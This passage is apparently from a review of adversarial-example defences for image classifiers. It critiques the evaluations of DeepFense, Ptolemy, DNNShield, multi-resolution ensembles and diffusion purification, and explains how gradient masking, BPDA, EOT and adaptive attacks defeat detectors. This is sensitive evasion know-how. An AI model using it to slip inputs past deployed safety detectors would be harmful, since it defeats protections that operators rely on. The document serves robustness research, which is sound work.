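For the adaptive test, Rouhani and colleagues used a Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, using code that Carlini had released for attacking another defence, MagNet. The attacker has to fool the victim and every latent defender. "Attacks stopped" in the table is the share of attacks that failed. "Distortion" is the L2 size of the attacker's changes, divided by the size needed when there are no defenders. A higher security parameter (SP) means a stricter threshold.

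| Defenders | Stopped, SP 1% | False positives | Distortion | Stopped, SP 5% | False positives | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.9% | 1.04× | 46% | 6.9% | 1.09× |
| 2 | 53% | 4.4% | 1.11× | 63% | 11.2% | 1.28× |
| 4 | 64% | 6.1% | 1.12× | 69% | 16.2% | 1.28× |
| 8 | 65% | 7.8% | 1.31× | 81% | 21.9% | 1.63× |
| 16 | 66% | 8.4% | 1.38× | 84% | 27.6% | 1.57× |

Training several defenders in sequence seems to stop more attacks than tightening the threshold on a single defender, at roughly the same false positive rate. Four defenders at SP 1% stop 64% of attacks with 6.1% false positives, while one defender at SP 5% stops 46% with 6.9% false positives.

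The benefit of adding defenders shrinks quickly at the looser setting, though. Going from 4 defenders to 16 quadruples the computation and stops only 2% more of the attacks, although the attacker's changes also get larger. At SP 5%, the same increase stops another 15%, but false positives rise from 16.2% to 27.6%.

The false positive rates also suggest that the defenders tend to make the same mistakes on legitimate inputs. If 16 defenders each flagged 2.9% of legitimate digits independently, and any one flag raised the alarm, the combined false positive rate would be about 38%. The measured rate is 8.4%. The claim that the defenders are negatively correlated concerns adversarial inputs, and Rouhani and colleagues don't report the correlation there directly.

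### How many false alarms this means

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and that the MNIST rates carry over. With 16 defenders, the two settings give:

| Setting | Attacks stopped | False alarms | False alarms per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 1% | 66 | about 84,000 | about 1,270 |
| SP 5% | 84 | about 276,000 | about 3,290 |

The stricter setting stops 18 more attacks and adds about 192,000 false alarms, or more than 10,000 for each extra attack stopped. If a camera on a vehicle or drone took 30 images a second, the detector would raise about eight false alarms every second at this setting.

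Even this is probably too favourable to the detector. An adaptive attacker who has copies of the victim and the defenders can test an attack before sending it. The 84 failed attacks might never reach the service, in which case nearly all the alarms would be false.

The attacker can also try another image. Someone who wants the system to read a 3 as an 8 may not care which 3 it is. If the attempts are independent and each image has a 16% chance of success, the attacker needs about six images on average to find one that works, or about three at the looser setting.

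### What the adaptive test leaves out

DeepFense has not been tested against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN or ImageNet. Even when the attacker is unaware of the defenders, it does worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on MNIST, so the MNIST result is a poor guide to how it would do against adaptive attacks on those two datasets.

The group also did not attack the input defenders, so the test doesn't show how much protection they would add against someone trying to fool their dictionaries. Rouhani and colleagues say that the input defenders easily catch heavily distorted images, which is plausible for large, irregular changes.

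A bigger problem is that the group reports no check that the attack had converged, meaning it had found about the best result it could. There is good reason to think it hadn't. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change but sets no fixed limit on its size, so an attacker can turn a 3 into a genuine 8 from the test set. The victim will almost certainly label it 8, and the defenders at SP 5% let through about 72% of legitimate digits. If one genuine 8 fails, the attacker can try another. This isn't a useful attack, but it shows that for almost any starting image, there are inputs that get the label the attacker wants and pass every defender.

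The attack fails on 84% of images either because the search got stuck or because the experiment had an unreported limit on distortion. The 84% figure therefore measures how often this search failed, not how many digits are safe from small changes. The reported distortion also falls unexpectedly, from 1.63 to 1.57, as the number of defenders rises from 8 to 16. This could be because the average covers a different set of successful attacks, or because the search sometimes misses the smallest change.

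The choice of loss function also matters, as Carlini and Wagner's comparison showed. The DeepFense paper doesn't describe how the group adapted the MagNet code to the defenders' distance thresholds. A search with a different loss, more iterations or several starting points might do much better.

### Comparison with rival defences

In the same table, Rouhani and colleagues compare DeepFense with MagNet and APE-GAN, which clean inputs, and with a method from the paper *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*. MagNet stopped 1% of attacks and the other two stopped none, so DeepFense looks far better.

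The magazine article relabels these results as grey-box. Rouhani and colleagues define a grey-box attacker there as one who knows how the defence works but doesn't have the parameters of the model or the defence. The comparison is therefore, if anything, unfair to DeepFense on this point, because the rival defences faced a weaker attacker than it did and still failed almost completely.

The gap is smaller when measured by distortion. An attacker needed changes 1.37 times as large to beat MagNet, compared with 1.38 times for 16 DeepFense defenders at SP 1%. The size of the change is the more informative measure for an attack without a budget, and on it DeepFense at its looser setting is about level with a defence that the group regards as broken. However, DeepFense faced the stronger attacker, and at SP 5% it raised the distortion to 1.57. The table gives no false positive rates for the rivals,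 so the improvements can't be weighed against any difference in false positives.

### The claims and the evidence for them

In the conference paper, Rouhani and colleagues describe the method as robust against adaptive white-box attacks and write that a high security parameter (SP) "assures full detection of adversarial samples". An SP of 100% would achieve this by flagging practically every input, including legitimate ones. In the adaptive test, however, about one attack in six succeeded even at the highest setting.

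Rouhani and colleagues go further in the magazine article, writing that their method withstands the strongest known white-box attack by "provably increasing the robustness of the underlying model". Neither the article nor the conference paper contains a proof. A proof would make DeepFense a certified defence, and one test on MNIST can't replace it, even if the result is good.

DeepFense claims to withstand FGS, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks in both black-box and white-box settings, but it reports adaptive results only for Carlini-Wagner. It also argues that inputs built against the victim model don't transfer to the defenders, and that this guarantees good performance against white-box attacks. The lack of transfer doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker who has access to the defenders doesn't need to rely on transfer.

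The evidence suggests that the defenders made one kind of adaptive attack less successful on MNIST and forced the attacker to make larger changes to the input, while also raising many false alarms. This is a real improvement over having no defence, but it is far from general robustness to white-box attacks.

Attacks by outside researchers could have settled some of this. Rouhani and colleagues released their code and challenged others to attack it. There appears to be no published attack on DeepFense from outside the group, although one in a thesis or code repository could easily have gone unnoticed. A February 2025 copy of the publisher's record for their paper lists ten of the works that cite it, including several hardware designs, two surveys and some other defences. None of their titles suggests an attack on DeepFense.

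This silence is weak evidence either way. It would count in DeepFense's favour if skilled attackers had tried and given up, but there is no sign that they tried. People who break defences have to choose their targets, and a paper at a chip-design conference is easy to overlook. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, for example, took the case study in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* from defences at a machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018.

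Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten recent detectors similar to DeepFense and defeated all of them by constructing new loss functions. They didn't test DeepFense, and it could be better than all ten. But someone in 2018 who knew only that a new detector had passed its designers' own tests should probably have expected it to fail against a determined attacker.

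### Ptolemy and activation paths

Later designers of run-time detectors could compare their work with DeepFense and had more guidance on how to test. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) examines which of the attacked network's own neurons lead to its answer, instead of using extra copies of the network. The idea is that an altered image of a 3 may be labelled 8, but it reaches that label through different neurons than a real 8 does.

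The basic version of Ptolemy works backwards from the output. Suppose the neuron for the predicted class has a value of 1.0, the sum of contributions of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 from four neurons in the layer before. Ptolemy ranks the contributions and keeps the smallest set that adds up to at least a fraction θ of the total. With θ = 0.6, it keeps the first two neurons, which together contribute 0.8. It then repeats the procedure for each of those neurons, layer by layer, back to the first layer. The neurons it keeps make up the input's activation path, which Ptolemy stores as a string of ones and zeros. Even at θ = 0.9, the path usually contains less than 5% of the network's neurons.

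Before deployment, the developer computes the paths of correctly classified training images and merges them into one path for each class, which includes every neuron that appears in any of that class's image paths. Ptolemy then measures how much of a new input's path lies inside the path of its predicted class. If 180 of the input's 200 important neurons are in the class path, the overlap is 90%. An overlap of 55%, or 110 neurons, would be more suspicious. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then classifies the input as adversarial or normal.

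This method needs the classes to have different paths, and how different they are depends on the dataset. Gan and colleagues found that the paths of ten ImageNet classes were 36.2% similar on average in AlexNet, while those of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were 61.2% similar in ResNet18. Detection also depends on θ. On AlexNet, the basic version had an average AUC of 0.86 at θ = 0.1, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.9, where the class paths begin to overlap more.

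The basic version is also slow. At θ = 0.5, it multiplies the running time by 12.3 on AlexNet and by 195.4 on ResNet18. A faster version picks out neurons with large values while the network is still running. It adds only 2.1% to the running time on AlexNet, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 2%. This version is somewhat less accurate, and on AlexNet it did slightly worse than one of the older detectors in the comparison.

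Gan and colleagues also compare Ptolemy with DeepFense on CIFAR-10. They report that even the least accurate version of Ptolemy has an AUC 0.11 higher on average than DeepFense with 16 defenders. This result is hard to interpret because the source of the DeepFense baseline is unclear. The paper describes a best-effort reimplementation of DeepFense on Ptolemy's hardware, but elsewhere Gan and colleagues write that they took DeepFense's accuracy directly from its own papers. The baseline must have been lower than the average of the five CIFAR-10 AUCs in the magazine article, which is 0.935, because adding 0.11 to that gives 1.045 and an AUC can't exceed 1.

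Gan and colleagues also write that DeepFense's CIFAR-10 tests used ResNet18, but the DeepFense paper lists a simpler stack of convolutional layers. For the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, they give an AUC of 0.96 for Ptolemy and 0.93 for DeepFense, which does match the magazine article. Ptolemy may well be the better detector against attackers who don't know about the defence, but probably by less than 0.11. The comparison doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

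For their own adaptive test, Gan and colleagues needed a way around the ranking and thresholding steps, which have no useful gradient. They took a legitimate image $x_t$ from another class and looked for a change $\delta$ that makes the attacked image produce the same neuron values:

$$\min_\delta \sum_i \|z_i(x+\delta)-z_i(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the list of values at layer $i$. They ran PGD towards five such images and kept the result with the smallest loss. If all the values match, the paths must match too. Detection got worse as the attack covered more of AlexNet's eight layers, but Gan and colleagues conclude that Ptolemy still detects these inputs effectively.

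This is a more careful test than DeepFense's. It uses a large image dataset and an attack built for the detector, and Gan and colleagues state that they checked for convergence. But the attack tries to match all the neurons' values, which is much harder than what it needs to do. The attacker only has to keep the important neurons inside the class path, which merges paths from many images. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that matching all the values is sufficient but not necessary. They briefly tried searching for matching paths directly, got badly distorted images, and left cleverer searches to future work.

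The attack may be weak. When it matched only three layers, Ptolemy caught its inputs more easily than inputs from ordinary attacks that ignore the detector. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because they can always use the ordinary attack instead.

Gan and colleagues cite guidance by Carlini and others that an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, so evaluations should measure how much distortion it needs. They report a 100% success rate with a mean squared error of 0.007, but they count an attack as successful if it fools the victim model. A detector's evaluation should also give the distortion at which the attack escapes detection. On this, they say only that detection falls to zero once the image has completely turned into another class. The code for their detector, Ptolemy, is public, but there doesn't seem to be a published outside attack on it either.

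### HASI and DNNShield

Another approach is to disturb the network and see whether its answer changes. *HASI*, by Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues at Ohio State University (2021), runs each input through the network normally and then again with some of the weights removed. DNNShield is the group's later version of the same defence. The two papers' detection rates and results against defence-aware attacks match, so they count as one set of evidence.

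The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. If the probabilities for two classes go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2. If they go to 0.3 and 0.7, it is 1.2. The detector passes the input if the distance is very small and flags it if the distance is very large. If the distance is in between, the detector does another noisy run and averages the distances.

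The noise must be strong enough to expose attacks without disrupting the network's answers to legitimate inputs. In the DNNShield paper, Samavatian and colleagues report that the highest fixed noise level caught most attacks but also flagged 80% of legitimate images. DNNShield therefore adapts the noise to the network's confidence. Removing weights completely at random produced false positive rates above 90%, so the final design removes the smallest weights first and randomises only how many it takes from each filter.

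With these choices, DNNShield detected 86% of attacks on one ImageNet network, VGG16, and 88% on another, ResNet50, with 6% false positives on both. It did especially well against attacks with a high confidence parameter κ. For one Carlini-Wagner attack on VGG16, raising κ from 10 to 70 cut the detection rate of an older detector, Feature Squeezing, from 84% to 6%, while DNNShield's rate fell only from 91% to 84%. The attacker knew nothing about either detector, so an attack with strong enough settings can defeat a detector without being designed to evade it. That is a reason to be cautious about DeepFense's MNIST results, which stop at κ = 10, though the same κ can represent different attack strengths on different networks.

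Samavatian and colleagues also built an attack on the detector itself. It alters an image to bring its class probabilities close to those of a legitimate image of another class, so that the two might also react to noise in the same way. A weight β controls how strongly the attack favours matching these probabilities. In the table, "fooled" is the share of attacks that change the victim's answer, "flagged" is the share of those that DNNShield catches, and "escaped" is calculated from the other two.

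| β | VGG16 fooled | Flagged | Escaped | ResNet50 fooled | Flagged | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 95% | 5% | 100% | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 81% | 11% | 31% | 39% | 19% |

The 39% detection rate on ResNet50 is less alarming than it looks, because at that setting the attack fooled the victim model only 31% of the time and left visible distortion. The β = 0.01 setting is more useful to an attacker, since nearly as many inputs escape with less than a fifth of the distortion.

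But ordinary attacks do about as well as the adaptive attack, or better. A standard Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, made without knowledge of DNNShield, went undetected 33% of the time on VGG16 and 18% on ResNet50. On VGG16 its average L2 distortion was 10.44, almost the same as the adaptive attack's 10.14 at β = 0.01, yet DNNShield missed only 5% of those adaptive inputs. As with Ptolemy, the designers' adaptive attack clearly wasn't finding the detector's weak points, so its low success rate is poor evidence that the detector has few.

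Samavatian and colleagues also tried including the random noise while generating the attack, so that the resulting input would still work despite the noise. They report that the attack couldn't converge because the noise kept varying, and treat this as evidence for DNNShield. But Athalye and colleagues found that defences can appear to defeat iterative attacks by making gradients unhelpful, and that attackers can get around this. The failure to converge may therefore be due to the choice of attack rather than the strength of the defence.

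## Gradient masking, or why an attack can fail against a weak model

Most attacks find adversarial inputs by following gradients, so a defence that spoils the gradients can make attacks fail even though all the adversarial inputs still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it may have happened in Samavatian and colleagues' test of DNNShield.

### A staircase

Suppose two models each take a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and label it "8" if its score is at least 0.5 and "3" otherwise. Model A uses the score $s(x)=x$. Model B rounds $x$ down to the nearest tenth, $s(x)=\lfloor 10x\rfloor/10$, so the graph of its score is a staircase. The two models label every input identically, because the rounded score is at least 0.5 exactly when $x$ is.

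An attacker starts at $x=0.47$ with a budget of 0.05. Model A's gradient is 1, so FGS moves the input to 0.52 and the answer changes from 3 to 8. Model B's gradient is 0 because each stair is flat, so FGS leaves the input at 0.47. PGD also fails unless its random starting point lands above 0.5. Someone who tested only with gradient attacks would call A broken and B robust, although they are the same classifier.

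Robustness at $x=0.47$ means that no point between 0.42 and 0.52 gets a different label. It depends only on those labels, whereas masking concerns the slope of the score, which the attacker uses to search for a point with a different label. The attacker could instead try random points, about one in five of which would work here, or attack model A and use the result against B.

### Three forms of masking and their remedies

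Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from how a defence is built. They describe three forms.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step such as rounding or JPEG compression that has no useful derivative. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but swaps in a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If a cleaning step $g$ returns something close to its input, the stand-in can simply be the identity function, which gives

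$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

On the staircase, BPDA computes B's score but uses A's gradient, and the attack then works on the first step. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the score and the gradient worked far less well or not at all, presumably because the attacker is then attacking a different model. BPDA would also be a natural attack to try on DeepFense's non-differentiable input defenders.

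Shattering can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that were so confident that their gradients came out as exactly zero. If the right class leads by, say, 110 in raw score, the other class has a probability of about $10^{-48}$. That is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores 0 and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero. A modified loss based on differences between raw scores fixed the problem.

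Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the input or the network at random. The gradient from one run reflects that run's random choices and may be a poor guide to the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages over the randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\;\approx\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

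Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and the randomness adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single sample has the right sign about 58% of the time. Averaging 100 samples cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, and the average has the right sign about 98% of the time.

Vanishing and exploding gradients typically arise when a defence runs a loop, for example to clean an image in many small steps. Differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through a very deep network. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about $2\times10^{-10}$ of its original size, and if each step multiplies it by 1.2, it grows by a factor of about 80 million.

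The remedy is to reformulate the problem so that the attacker doesn't need to go through the loop. The attacker writes the input as $x=h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the cleaning step leaves its outputs alone, $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then searches over $z$. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network $G$ can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched directly among the generator's outputs by minimising

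$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. They found adversarial digits needing only 1.46 times the distortion that fooled the undefended classifier.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues used these remedies to test the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Their attacker had full access to the classifier and the defence, but knew only the distribution of any random choices, not the choices themselves. The attacks stayed within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

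Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Six of those fell completely and one partially. The table gives four examples.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-measured | Remedy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
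| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial inputs, but its main effect was to mask the gradients. Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell to 0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to the 30% shown in the table, but adversarial training alone achieved 47%. The designers had trained their network against a weak attack, which apparently gave it less protection than ordinary adversarial training would have.

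The paper that proposed random resizing and padding dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT doesn't need to cover them all, because it can estimate the average from a sample.

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. They found adversarial images among the generator's outputs that would have beaten the defence if it always found the nearest output. Its search is imperfect, though, and often replaces such images with harmless ones. They switched to BPDA and succeeded on 45% of digits. The imperfect search was therefore protecting the defence, and it's hard to know how many of the remaining 55% a better attack would succeed on.

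One of the seven was a detector, although its designers said they hadn't meant it as a defence. It measures how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours are spread out. Its designers attacked it by trying to lower that measure, but the attack never succeeded, because an input's nearest neighbours change as the attack alters it and the gradient for the current neighbours points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues instead made high-confidence adversarial inputs against the classifier alone. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

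The two defences that didn't rely on masking were adversarial training, by Mądry and colleagues, and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues couldn't push the accuracy of either below what had been claimed, although the claim for the variant was only about 16% accuracy at roughly half the perturbation budget.

### Warning signs

A tester can often spot masking without designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

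- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. Since an iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, it has probably got stuck.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access. Inputs made on another network cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
- An attack with an unlimited budget falls short of 100% success. The designers of Defense-GAN ran such an attack, and it succeeded less than 5% of the time on their strongest model. DeepFense's adaptive test has the same problem.
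- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial inputs that a gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't lead to much more success. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that one attack's success didn't rise steadily with the budget on one of its networks.

These tests take little effort to run and catch many mistakes, but passing them doesn't prove that gradients are useful. Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case of gradient masking.

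### The multi-resolution ensemble

This was well known by 2024, but a new defence still went wrong in much the same way. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* feeds a network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added. Small classifiers attached to several layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores so that one overconfident layer can't determine the answer. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores, and takes the third-highest result for each class.

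The defence's reported robust accuracy without adversarial training was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. An unlimited attack towards the class "cat", starting from a blank image, also produced an image with cat-like features. Researchers had seen this in robust models before, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, tested the released code at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface, which became much smoother when they switched off the randomness. To check the original attack, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was sure to have an adversarial version nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures were weak evidence that the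 defence worked.

Their own attack started with PGD and added one change at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more samples and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

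Replacing CrossMax with a plain average caused the biggest single drop in measured robustness on CIFAR-10. To test whether CrossMax was providing real protection, Zhang and colleagues tried inputs made against the averaged version on the original network. These worked better than inputs made against the original directly, so CrossMax was mostly masking gradients, perhaps because the layer that supplies the third-highest score keeps switching as the input changes.

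Combining this attack with another reduced accuracy slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so they could be off by several percentage points, but not by enough to make the original claim true. The results also show that gradients that look like a cat are weak evidence of robustness.

The first version of this re-evaluation contained a serious mistake. The attack ran in stages, and the code measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final changes could be ten times as large as allowed. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues published corrected results in February 2025. They now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate script, which seems a sensible rule for anyone who claims to have broken a defence.

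### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification has taken longer to sort out, because it combines a long loop with a lot of randomness. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which adds noise to a possibly attacked image $x_a$ and then has the diffusion model remove it. The noisy image is

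$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time $t^*$ increases. With too little noise the attack survives, and with too much the image loses its content. For CIFAR-10 they used $t^*=0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, that gives $\alpha\approx0.90$ and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a pixel by about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is typically around five times as large.

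Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, they reported between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier.

They did try to attack the defence properly. Storing every denoising step to compute the gradient takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. They also averaged over 20 random samples. But one of their results looks like a warning in hindsight. When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

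#### Better gradients

The adjoint method gives exact gradients in theory but depends on a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead takes gradients directly through a shortened version of the purification process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% with these gradients and 74.38% with the adjoint method. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a separate loss at each denoising step, reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%.

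Lee and Kim found that BPDA left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy, about 35 points more than their own attack did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a plausible reason for BPDA's weakness. JPEG compression and blurring return something close to the original image, so BPDA can replace them with the identity function when it computes gradients. A diffusion model changes even clean images considerably, so the identity function gives the wrong gradient. Surviving BPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the function that replaces the defence behaves like it.

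#### How to count a random defence

DiffPure is random, so the same image may get the right label once and the wrong one the next time. If an attacked image gets a wrong label in 10% of purifications, a test that purifies it once will usually count it as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. If the service instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, it will almost always get the right label.

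Most early evaluations purified the final image only once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this understates the risk when attackers can resubmit an image. It also argues that EOT averages conflicting gradients from different purifications, and that attacks should concentrate on the vulnerable purifications instead.

Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of removing the perturbation from the effect of randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the random draws and concludes that these defences mostly evade attacks through randomness and do little to remove the perturbation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same random draws for the attack and the test, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, 29.5% remains.

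*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* treats the lost 48 points as gradient masking. This is a little harsh, since a real attacker normally can't predict the random draws, and Athalye and colleagues didn't let their attacker predict them either. Unpredictability can be an obstacle to an attacker who gets one try, but it is much less of one if the attacker can average over many draws in advance or try again.

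#### Errors in the test code

In *DiffBreak* (2024, last revised February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found that even the supposedly exact gradients in earlier work were often wrong. In some code, rounding probably made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Much of the code also used too few EOT samples because it purified them one at a time. The researchers fixed these problems and re-ran the attacks on 256 CIFAR-10 images, again at 8/255. "Every purification right" means that the system made no errors at any attack step, with ten purifications per step for the first two defences and 128 for the third. The attacker knew the defence but not the random draws.

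| Defence | Earlier figure | Every purification right | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.26% | 4.30% | 27.73% |

The earlier DiffPure figure is for a smaller classifier, and stricter counting explains part of each drop, but the gradients also matter. With ten purifications per step, Wang and colleagues' version of a standard full-gradient attack had left DiffPure with 36.91% accuracy, more than twice what Kassis and colleagues found.

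MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. That guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it a second time, which standard software doesn't do by default. The attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow. The masking came from the test code rather than the defence, but readers couldn't have known this from the results.

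*TARO* (2026) describes the same problem for any purifier that cleans an image by gradient descent. A step $x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\nabla L(x_k)$ has the derivative $I-\eta H$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. If the software treats $\nabla L$ as a constant, only $I$ remains. The tester is then using BPDA with the identity as a stand-in, probably without knowing it.

Kassis and colleagues also disagree with Wang and colleagues about whether diffusion purification needs special attacks. They argue that the denoiser is a neural network, so an ordinary attack with correct gradients can steer it into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. Under majority voting, DiffHammer's method beat the ordinary attack on DiffPure by only three images out of 256, and it did clearly worse on GDMP. When a single error counted as a failure, however, DiffPure's accuracy was 10.16% under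 DiffHammer's method and 17.19% under the ordinary attack, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute this difference to random variation, which seems hasty. Special attacks may still help in some settings, but correct gradients clearly matter more than the early work assumed.

Diffusion purification gives some protection against small L-infinity changes, especially with majority voting, but much less than its designers claimed. With voting, DiffPure scores 39.45%, well below the 65.24% of the adversarially trained network that it had supposedly beaten. Testing it takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports using two data-centre GPUs for two days to attack a weakened version with only nine diffusion steps. That version had 14.1% worst-case robustness after 100 iterations of PGD.

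Even with voting, protection depends on the kind of change the attacker makes. Added noise easily hides separate changes to individual pixels, but smooth changes across neighbouring pixels tend to survive it. Kassis and colleagues built an attack from such smooth changes and limited it with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, instead of an L-infinity budget. Against this attack, DiffPure with majority voting kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Using an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.78%.

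## Adaptive attacks and the defences they broke

BPDA, EOT and similar techniques give an attacker usable gradients, but the attacker must first work out that a defence requires them. Many defences also fail when the gradients are already usable, because their designers tested them with attacks that optimised the wrong objective. Adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one particular defence, therefore overturned most claims of robustness.

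### What counts as adaptive

An attack is adaptive against a defence if the attacker knows how the defence works and has chosen the attack's objective, search method and settings to defeat it. Whether a PGD attack is adaptive therefore depends on which defence it is used against and whether the attacker has tailored it to that defence.

Whether an attacker is adaptive doesn't depend on access to the model's parameters. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish adaptive attackers from "static" ones, who are unaware of the defence, and give both white-box access to the model. Carlini and Wagner, in their study of ten detectors, also consider an adaptive attacker without white-box access to the defence. This attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how its owner trained it, but doesn't have its parameters. The attacker can train a similar detector,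 attack the copy and hope that the same attack works on the original.

A strong attack is not necessarily an adaptive one. The designers of Sabre, a 2024 defence, wrote that it was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that they meant AutoAttack had done no better than PGD. But AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, and its creators describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 defences. AutoAttack's creators had tried it on four of them, and on two it succeeded only partly where the adaptive attacks succeeded completely.

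A generic attack with one added loss term, such as a penalty for being detected, counts as adaptive because it uses some knowledge of the defence. But its failure is weak evidence of robustness unless the combined objective is the right one and the search can optimise it. An adaptive attack may not need an extra term. One of the ten detectors blurred each image with a 3-by-3 average before classifying it, which undid 80% of low-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks. Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as another layer of the network and ran the ordinary attack on the combined network. The attack needed no larger changes to the images than it did without the blur.

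### How to build one

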